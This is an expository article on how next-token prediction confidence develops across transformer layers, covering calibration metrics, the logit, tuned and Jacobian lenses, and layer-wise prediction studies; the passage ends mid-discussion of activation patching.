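# How prediction confidence forms across the layers of transformer language models

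## How a transformer produces a next-token probability, and what confidence means

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which compute those probabilities in a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to many dozens in large ones. The model outputs only the last layer's prediction, but the vectors passed between layers keep the same format throughout, so researchers with access to a model's internals can also work out what it would have predicted had the computation stopped at layer 5 or layer 20. Doing this at every layer shows where the final token becomes the most probable, where its probability becomes large, and whether a late layer replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

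### From text to logits

Given the text "The kettle is on the", a transformer predicts the next token at the position of the last token, "the". In GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model still used in research, the computation at that position starts with a learned vector of 768 numbers for the token "the". The model adds a second vector of the same length for the token's place in the text. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains that this sum is the start of the residual stream. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token position, and every layer adds its output to it. This framing comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

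A layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "the" can come to depend on "kettle" and "on". The feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, then processes each position by itself. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the order for GPT-2: normalise the stream, apply attention, add the result to the stream, normalise again, apply the MLP, add that result too. The order varies a little between models. GPT-J, for instance, runs attention and the MLP in parallel from a single normalisation, according to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026). In either arrangement one equation covers the whole layer:

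$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $F_l(h_l)$ is everything that the layer adds.

After the last layer come three more steps, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set out in detail. A final normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The unembedding, a large matrix, then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

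$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

More recent models are larger but have much the same structure. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers, a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. It uses a slightly simpler normalisation before each attention and feed-forward block.

### Why one can ask for a prediction at layer l

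Each layer only adds to the stream, so the vector that reaches the final normalisation is the stream at layer $l$ plus the contributions of the remaining layers. A later layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels it. The stream at layer $l$ has the same number of dimensions as the final vector, so the final normalisation and the unembedding can be applied to it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting the remaining contributions to zero. The result is always a probability distribution but not always a meaningful one, which is why more careful readouts exist.

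The equation fits some architectures better than others. It is cleanest where normalisation acts on a copy of the stream before each block, as in GPT-2 and gpt-oss. In BERT and other models that normalise after the addition, each layer rescales all that came before it, and the stream is no longer a plain running total. DeepSeek (2026) went further in its V4 models and replaced the single stream with several parallel ones:

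$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ merges the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output back over them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another as they pass to the next layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) presents this design as a generalisation of the standard equation. Getting an intermediate prediction from such a model requires first choosing how to combine the streams, a choice that GPT-2 does not require.

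### Measuring confidence

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the model produced logits of 4, 2 and 1 after "The kettle is on the". The table shows the resulting probabilities alongside those that would result if every logit were halved.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 4 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.63 |
| table | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.23 |
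| floor | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

In this literature, confidence usually means how concentrated the next-token distribution is, which can be measured in several ways. Here the top probability is 0.84, and the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.73. The entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is 0.76 bits, on a scale where zero means certainty and 1.58 bits means an even split over three tokens. Halving the logits lowers the top probability to 0.63 and the gap to 0.40, and raises the entropy to 1.31 bits, so confidence falls by all three measures.

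These measures can disagree. If one token has probability 0.5 and a single rival has the other 0.5, the gap is zero and the entropy is one bit. If the rival's half is instead spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the gap rises to almost 0.5, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy rises to about 6 bits, which suggests much less. A claim that confidence rises at some layer is therefore incomplete unless it includes the measure used.

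Halving the logits also left "stove" in first place. The ranking of the top token is separate from how concentrated the distribution is, and real networks can change one without changing the other much. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, a Meta model, that change the entropy of the output considerably but hardly ever change the top-ranked token.

To compare whole distributions, such as those from two layers, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$, measures how poorly a distribution $q$ approximates a distribution $p$. It depends on the direction, and is 0.17 bits from the original kettle distribution to the flattened one but 0.21 bits the other way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint, which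 makes it symmetric and keeps it between zero and one bit.

### Calibration

None of these numbers depends on whether the kettle is actually on the stove. Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy requires many predictions with known outcomes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so when its top token gets 0.84, that token should be correct 84% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally as the condition that the average difference between correctness and top probability is zero at every level of top probability.

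The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, sort predictions into ten bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight the bins by size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

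Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem when scores cluster together. To assess how well a measure separates good answers from bad ones, researchers report AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

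A model's calibration depends heavily on its training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, in a base version (trained only to predict text) and an instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests). They measured calibration using the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question into the chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE rose from 0.04 in the base version to 0.24 in the tuned one. Müller and colleagues found an explanation in the probability distributions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single option whatever the question, with Mistral's models a notable exception. Results for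 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss also concentrated its probability on one option, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs across the options.

Base models' good calibration is a little surprising because, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, next-token training does not require the probability of an answer to match how often it is right. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why the two often match anyway. If a model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its training loss, and long training should find an improvement this easy. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available. They assume that training finds these improvements, with support from partial theory and their own experiments.

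### Tokens, answers and words

Next-token confidence is the same as confidence in the answer when a single token is the whole answer, as with the letter in a multiple-choice test. In other cases the two can differ. The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and longer phrasings tend to get lower probabilities whether or not they are true. The same answer can also be written as different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many replies, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence in its answer. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but models tuned by reinforcement learning and models that reasoned step by step were not.

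This is hard to reconcile with the results of Müller and colleagues, who tested four methods on long scientific answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models and found that only agreement between sampled answers was well calibrated. Their choice of metric may explain part of the disagreement. One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even for an overconfident model, as long as its accuracy rises with its confidence.

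A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 90% sure". This statement is generated text like any other, and it is only loosely related to the output probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models for a confidence score from 0 to 10 alongside their answers to eight classification tasks, and compared the score with the softmax probability of the chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. Verbal confidence also changes with factors that have no bearing on the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. On a scale from "very low" to "very high", the models' confidence ratings averaged 27 percentage points higher for the answers labelled as their own.

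### When output probabilities track correctness

The logits might still reflect little more than a preference for certain tokens. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using methods from the study of perception in animals. They showed models two patches of visual noise and asked which had the higher contrast, and set similar tasks on the size of circles and the roundness of shapes. They measured the difference between the logits of the two permitted answers. If "stove" and "table" were the only options, that difference would be 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88.

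Harder questions produce both smaller logit differences and more errors, so a correlation between the two would prove little. The experimenters therefore held difficulty fixed and varied only irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern. In Qwen 2.5 7B, larger logit differences still went with higher accuracy. They also tested a stricter prediction. If the logits reflect noisy evidence, stronger evidence should widen the difference on correct answers and narrow it on wrong ones, since an error on an easy question means that the noise barely outweighed the evidence. Qwen showed this pattern on all three tasks. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 did too, apart from one flat result in Gemma 3 and one task dropped for Gemma 4 because its accuracy was near chance. The pattern also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 had to recall which of two cities has the larger population, although Qwen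 got only 61.8% of those questions right.

In a further test, Qwen was told to withdraw its contrast judgement unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. Accuracy rose from 92.2% across all answers to 99.95% on the answers it kept. But it withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were right. So the logit difference sorted the answers very well, but the cut-off had almost nothing to do with the 60% in the instruction.

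The conditions are narrow because each question needs two options, a one-token answer, and a known quantity, such as contrast, that determines how strongly the question favours either option. The experimenters also had to fit a scaling factor on separate trials to turn logit differences into calibrated probabilities. With blurred pictures and questions about counting objects, the logit difference still helped to predict correctness, but the stricter pattern disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues consider that case undecided, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. That seems fair, but it leaves their stronger claim hard to test on most of what people ask a language model.

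These experiments all used the final logits, which are the result of a long sum. They don't show at what depth "stove" takes first place in the kettle example, at what depth its probability settles at 0.84, or which parts of the network are responsible for each.

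## Reading predictions from intermediate layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

To find the depth at which "stove" takes first place in the kettle example, researchers need a next-token distribution for every layer. The logit lens provides one by applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)\bigr)$$

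Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is the intermediate prediction at layer $l$, and the sequence of these predictions from the first layer to the last is the prediction trajectory. The method needs no training, and one run of the model produces the vectors for every layer.

*interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens and applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. The early layers' predictions were generally wrong but often sensible. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" before it changed to "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was first "million", and the model's final prediction was a comma.

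A network's intermediate vectors don't have to be decodable. A network could rotate the stream arbitrarily at every layer and compensate for the rotations later. It would then produce the same output as GPT-2, but its intermediate vectors would decode to nonsense. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why trained networks tend not to do this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so the easiest thing for a layer to learn is to leave the stream unchanged. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

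Belrose and colleagues later tested whether layers move the stream towards a better prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, they compared what each layer adds with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that makes the prediction worse. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but the similarity between random vectors in a space with so many dimensions rarely exceeds 0.0006. So layers push the prediction in the right direction, though most of what they add to the stream points elsewhere.

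### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens skips every layer from $l$ onwards, but during training the unembedding only received vectors that had passed through the whole network. A vector from a middle layer may be very different. The normalisation corrects the vector's size but not its direction. It can also do harm when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, as is common in transformers, because those few dominate the standard deviation and the normalisation then shrinks all the others.

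The logit lens worked less well on some models other than GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's early family of open models, and tried a version that keeps the last transformer layer as well as the final normalisation. This change helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the abstract of the original transformer paper as input, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

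The readouts failed in a different way for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, the top-ranked token was often the input token. For example, after "The kettle is on the", such a readout ranks "the" first. In BLOOM 560M, the input token often received very high probability, so a plot of top probability against depth would show strong confidence in a token that the model was not about to produce. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist found that the readouts almost never resembled the input, even in the early layers.

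A less visible problem affects readouts that look sensible. Take the lens's probability for each token, average it over a large body of text, and do the same for the final output. The lens is unbiased if the two averages match:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[q_l(v \mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p(v \mid x)\bigr] \quad \text{for every token } v$$

Here $q_l$ is the lens distribution at layer $l$, $p$ is the final distribution, and $x$ is the preceding text. Belrose and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two averages and found that it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens gives tokens a sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them, and at 5 bits a thirty-second, taking a geometric average weighted by the final layer's probabilities. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart, although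 Pythia 12B is 75 times larger. Differences between individual predictions can cancel out in the averages, so the mean divergence of individual predictions from the final output must be at least as large.

### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens adds two corrections, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the stream holds only two numbers. The logit for "stove" is the second number, and the logit for "table" is its negative. If the stream at some layer is (2, −1), the logit lens gives "stove" a logit of −1 and "table" a logit of 1, so the probability of "stove" is 0.12.

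Replacing the missing layers' contributions with zero is arbitrary. If those contributions are not zero on average, the network may have come to rely on their average as a constant. The first correction therefore adds a learned constant vector to the stream. If the later layers add 1 to the second number on average, the corrected vector is (2, 0), and "stove" and "table" each have a probability of 0.50.

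A constant doesn't help if the layer stores its evidence in a different part of the vector than the unembedding reads. Belrose and colleagues call this mismatch representational drift. They studied it in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers, which record how its coordinates vary together. Layer 4 introduced two outlier coordinates that dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. In the models they studied, the representation often changed sharply at the last layer too, which is a problem for the logit lens because it reads every layer as if it were the last.

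The second correction is a learned matrix that translates one layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the toy example, suppose the evidence for "stove" is in the first number. A matrix that swaps the two numbers turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the probability of "stove" rises to 0.98. The stream is unchanged, so the whole increase in apparent confidence from 0.12 comes from the readout.

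Together the two corrections form an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Belrose and colleagues train $A_l$ and $b_l$ separately for each layer, and leave the model itself unchanged. The loss is the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

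The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the token that came next in the text. Where the model is wrong, training pushes the lens towards the same error. A lens trained on the correct next token could pick up information in the residual stream that has no effect on the model's prediction.

Training a tuned lens starts from the identity matrix, so the lens is at first identical to the logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, taken where possible from the validation portion of the model's pretraining data. A full set of lenses takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs. For GPT-2 Small, each layer's matrix has about 590,000 entries, whereas a new unembedding for that layer would have 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took considerably longer to train and often made worse predictions.

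### Fit and transfer

Perplexity measures how surprising the actual next token is under a set of predictions. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. On 16.4 million tokens of held-out text, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens for the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between separately trained models. The tuned lens also did better on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM, and it had far less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. However, the GPT-Neo lenses kept the last transformer layer, so their readings come from more than an affine map.

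A lens trained for one layer usually performed only modestly worse on nearby layers. In Pythia 12B, performance dropped more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and the drop was −0.78), which supports the drift explanation. Performance also dropped more when a lens trained on layers with the outlier coordinates was applied to layers without them than in the reverse case.

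Lenses also remained usable after some fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues applied lenses trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding. Compared with lenses trained on Vicuna itself, the transferred lenses increased the KL divergence from the final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and made no significant difference on conversations. Vicuna is an early chat model, so this one case is weak evidence about later models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

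Changing the prompt can also make a trained readout less reliable. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read labels from the residual stream, on vectors produced with one prompt. The probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with that prompt, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after various methods had optimised the prompt. Padding the prompt to a matching length lowered the scores similarly. This is indirect evidence about the tuned lens, but both probes and tuned lenses depend on the residual stream resembling what they were trained on.

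The tuned lens isn't always better than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) compared methods for interpreting the vectors that represent image patches inside a language model. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one of four pairings of language model and image encoder, and did worse on the other three. This may be because a model has little reason to predict any particular word at an image patch. On text, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens for 100 held-out prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and found no sign that the choice of lens had much effect on its results. This check was exploratory and used a single training run.

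### Causal tests

A lens could in principle recover the final prediction from traces in the stream that the model itself never uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues changed the stream and measured the effect on both the lens and the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, begins with a search for the direction in the stream that has the most influence on the lens. They erase a direction $v$ by replacing the stream's component along it with its average over the dataset. Setting it to zero could produce an unnatural vector, which is also why the tuned lens has a learned constant. The influence of $v$ on the lens $f$ is the average change in the output:

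$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $r(h, v)$ is the stream with $v$ erased. They then search for further directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, they erase each direction from the model's own stream, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. There was a slight mismatch the other way, since even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. The model therefore uses some information that the lens does not capture.

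A direction could still affect the lens and the model differently, for example by pushing the lens towards "stove" and the model towards "table". Belrose and colleagues therefore took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the stream's content along them with content from another, randomly chosen text. They compared the change in the lens's log probabilities (the stimulus) with the change in the model's (the response). They measured stimulus-response alignment with a cosine similarity that gives little weight to rare tokens. Alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

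*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes both lenses as correlational, because a token that can be decoded may play no part in the computation. The causal tests partly address this criticism by showing that the tuned lens and the model depend on much the same directions, at least in these two small models. But the network never calculates the lens's distribution at layer 10, and no later layer receives it, so the tests can't show that the model uses an intermediate prediction as such.

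### What a lens probability means

The tuned lens gives the best affine prediction of the model's final output from the hidden state at one layer and one position. Suppose it gives "stove" a probability of 0.45 at layer 10, and the final output gives it 0.84. The lower probability at layer 10 could have several causes.

The information needed for a prediction may not yet have reached the position being read. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and looked at the prediction just before the second "plasma". The word ranked low there until the last few layers. But many layers preserved it unusually well at the position of the first "plasma", so GPT-2 already had the information at that earlier position.

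The information may also be present in a form that no affine map can decode. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes an attention head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. Such a head gets a low score with or without the tuned lens. When the lens can't decode the information, its training loss pushes it towards an average of the possible final outputs. Suppose the lens can't distinguish between streams that lead to "stove" at 0.9 and "table" at 0.1 and equally common streams that lead to the reverse. The best it can do is give each token 0.5, even though every final output strongly favours one of them.

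This limitation is likely to matter most in early layers. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the error of the best possible affine map from each layer of Qwen3-8B to the model's final-layer vectors, and found that it shrank towards the output. They averaged those vectors over the current and later positions, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to next-token prediction. The error should still shrink with depth there, because the map has fewer layers left to approximate. We should therefore expect some rise in lens confidence with depth even if the model's answer is fixed early.

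A more flexible readout can find answers that the logit lens misses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which inserts an intermediate vector into a separate prompt and has the model continue from there. The paper used both methods to test whether the correct answer was already present at 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. At middle layers, the methods agreed on 75.6% of steps, and only Patchscopes found the answer in the rest. Some of this gap may arise because Patchscopes runs the vector through further layers, which could compute an answer that the vector did not yet contain.

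High confidence can also mislead, because a lens may reach a conclusion at an earlier layer than the model does. A lens at layer 10 is trained only to match the final output, so it may learn a shortcut to a conclusion that the model reaches at layer 20. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that on prompts requiring an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to jump to the output without showing the step. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) repeats an argument from Belrose and colleagues that a lens trained on the model's output can't learn more than the model has computed, but this holds for the network as a whole and not necessarily for a single layer.

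These researchers, at Anthropic, proposed a different readout called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ affects the final-layer stream at the same position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

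The readout is then $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$, and setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix recovers the logit lens. Because the average covers later positions, the Jacobian lens reveals words the model is disposed to produce at some point, not necessarily next. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout across a range of layers. The actual next token, "edly", ranked first only in the final layers.

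The Jacobian lens is therefore unsuitable for measuring next-token confidence except in layers close to the output, where it largely agrees with the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens picks up much of the same material, though less reliably. When the logit lens's top token at a middle layer differs from the final one, the model may not have changed its prediction. As in the citrus example, the earlier token may have been a concept the model was using rather than a first guess at the next word.

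An informal replication, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), confirms that the two lenses measure different things. On 60 prompts to GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested. It was also worse at recovering the few tokens after that, which is harder to explain by the lenses' different purposes. The author, a self-described beginner, fitted the lens on at most 150 text sequences and tested no model larger than GPT-2 Medium, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general.

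The replication also found that the last steps of GPT-2 add a constant to each token's logit regardless of the text, and that this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. At the first layer, the logit lens gave the model's eventual choice a median rank of 43 out of 50,257, but the median rank was 910 when the constant was subtracted. Much of what looks like an early prediction may therefore be a preference for common tokens, which are often correct.

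### Whether a trajectory is a belief being updated

Belrose and colleagues argue that the bias of the logit lens rules out reading a prediction trajectory as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. A rational agent can't expect to change its mind in a known direction, because if it expects to give "stove" a probability of 0.30 after more thought, it should give "stove" 0.30 already. So if the trajectory were a rational agent's belief, the average probability of each token would be the same at every layer.

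They support this with a betting argument. Suppose the lens at some layer gives "stove" an average probability of 0.10, while the final output gives it 0.30 and "stove" comes next 30% of the time. At the lens's odds, a ticket that pays a dollar if "stove" comes next costs ten cents. Someone who knows about the bias can make an average of 20 cents on each ticket for as long as the tickets sell at that price.

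One objection is that the standard argument is about learning new facts, while the later layers only continue a calculation on the same text. Belrose and colleagues cite work on logical induction, which extends the betting argument to reasoners that are uncertain about the results of their own computations. Such a reasoner may make errors that are hard to detect, but it shouldn't keep making one that a simple rule could exploit. A constant bias for or against particular tokens is about as simple as an error can be, so the argument still applies.

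The bias in the logit lens's predictions has two possible explanations. Either the intermediate vector doesn't represent a coherent belief, or it does and the logit lens decodes it incorrectly. The tuned lens gives some support to the second explanation, since an affine map is enough to remove most of the bias. But the tuned lens learned its correction from the model's final outputs, the same information the bettor exploits, so its success doesn't prove that the correct averages were already implicit in the residual stream.

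An unbiased readout is not necessarily a belief. A lens that ignored the text and always returned each token's overall frequency would have no bias. A more demanding test would collect all the cases in which the lens gives "stove" a probability of 0.30 and check that the final output also gives it 0.30 on average. This is calibration with the model's final output in place of the truth. The tuned lens's training loss encourages this calibration, but an affine map may not be able to achieve it, and the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured is only an average over all text.

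Lens measurements of confidence are safer to compare between prompts at the same layer than between layers. If top probability rises from layer 10 to layer 20, the cause may be a change in the residual stream or in the quality of the readout, because each layer has a different relationship to the unembedding. A difference in top probability between two sets of prompts at layer 10 is more likely to come from the model, because the same lens is used for both, provided that it works equally well on both sets.

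## How predictions develop with depth on ordinary text

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, traced next-token predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on passages of English Wikipedia cut at random points. They used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked token at every layer. They found that early layers favour common words and later layers replace most of them with words that fit the text, a pattern they call "guess-then-refine".

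### Common words come first

The ten most frequent tokens account for about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of the first-layer predictions that came from these ten tokens, and nearly all of those from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Llama3-8B behaved similarly.

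According to Gupta and colleagues, this happens because attention has had little chance to bring in context in the first layers, and the middle-layer MLPs that hold much of the model's factual knowledge come later. Without context or that knowledge, a common word is the best available prediction. The top-ranked word can still have a low probability, though. "The" makes up 4 to 5% of the text, so a readout that used no context could rank it first with a probability of about 0.05.

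The result also depends on the lens. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens greatly underestimating the probability of common tokens in those layers. But the tuned lens could overestimate it, because common tokens dominate the loss that trains it. To test this, they retrained the tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. If the lens had merely learned to predict "the" by default, this change should have removed most of those predictions. The control covers only one token, but it makes a training artefact less likely.

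Their other argument is weaker. They reason that an artefact would appear at every layer, since each layer's lens has the same loss, whereas common words dominate only the early layers. But a lens would default to common words only where it could decode little else, which is most likely in the early layers.

### Which tokens settle early

Models settle on some predictions in much earlier layers than others. Gupta and colleagues grouped the final predictions by part of speech and recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the final token first. For determiners such as "the", this was around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it was about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers to predict harder tokens.

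The preference for common words could produce much the same pattern by itself. If the readout ranks "the" first at the first layer for most passages, then whenever the final prediction is "the", it will seem to have formed at the first layer. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which each token moved into first place, and the order of the word classes stayed the same. This measure has the same problem, because a default token that matches the final prediction can stay in first place throughout.

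Factual answers are a better test, since most names are not among the most common tokens. Given "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model should continue with "New York City". For three-token answers that Pythia-6.9B got right, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This makes sense, because "New York" is already in the text when the model predicts "City". Some later tokens may still be easy just because they are common, such as the full stops in "Washington D.C."

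One-token answers settled after about 15 layers in Pythia-6.9B and 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took about 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before it can start. However, this difference disappeared for wrong answers, even though the later tokens of a wrong answer still generally settled in earlier layers than its first. Short and long answers also belong to different questions, so it is hard to attribute the difference to anticipation.

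A token can also become the top prediction, drop in rank and return to the top in a later layer. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) measured both the first layer at which the logit lens ranked the correct answer first and the layer from which it stayed first. The model, a 12-layer GPT-2, had to answer questions using several documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle of the prompt, the answer first reached the top rank at a similar depth as in other arrangements but took more layers to stay there. Accuracy was also lowest for that arrangement. Reports of the depth at which an answer emerges should therefore specify which of these two layers was measured.

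### Gathering the options, then choosing one

Gupta and colleagues looked more closely at the intermediate stages by using questions with a fixed set of answers. They gave the models four worked examples followed by a question. The questions came from MMLU, which has options A to D, and from three classification tasks, including SST, in which the model labels text "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers rose to the top ranks together in the first half of the network, then competed for first place in the second half. On MMLU, the lead in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

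These findings all come from the tuned lens, so Gupta and colleagues tested them with activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on an SST question and saved the residual stream vector at layer $l$, at the position where the model was about to answer. They then ran the model on an MMLU question, replaced the vector at the same layer and answer position with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers.

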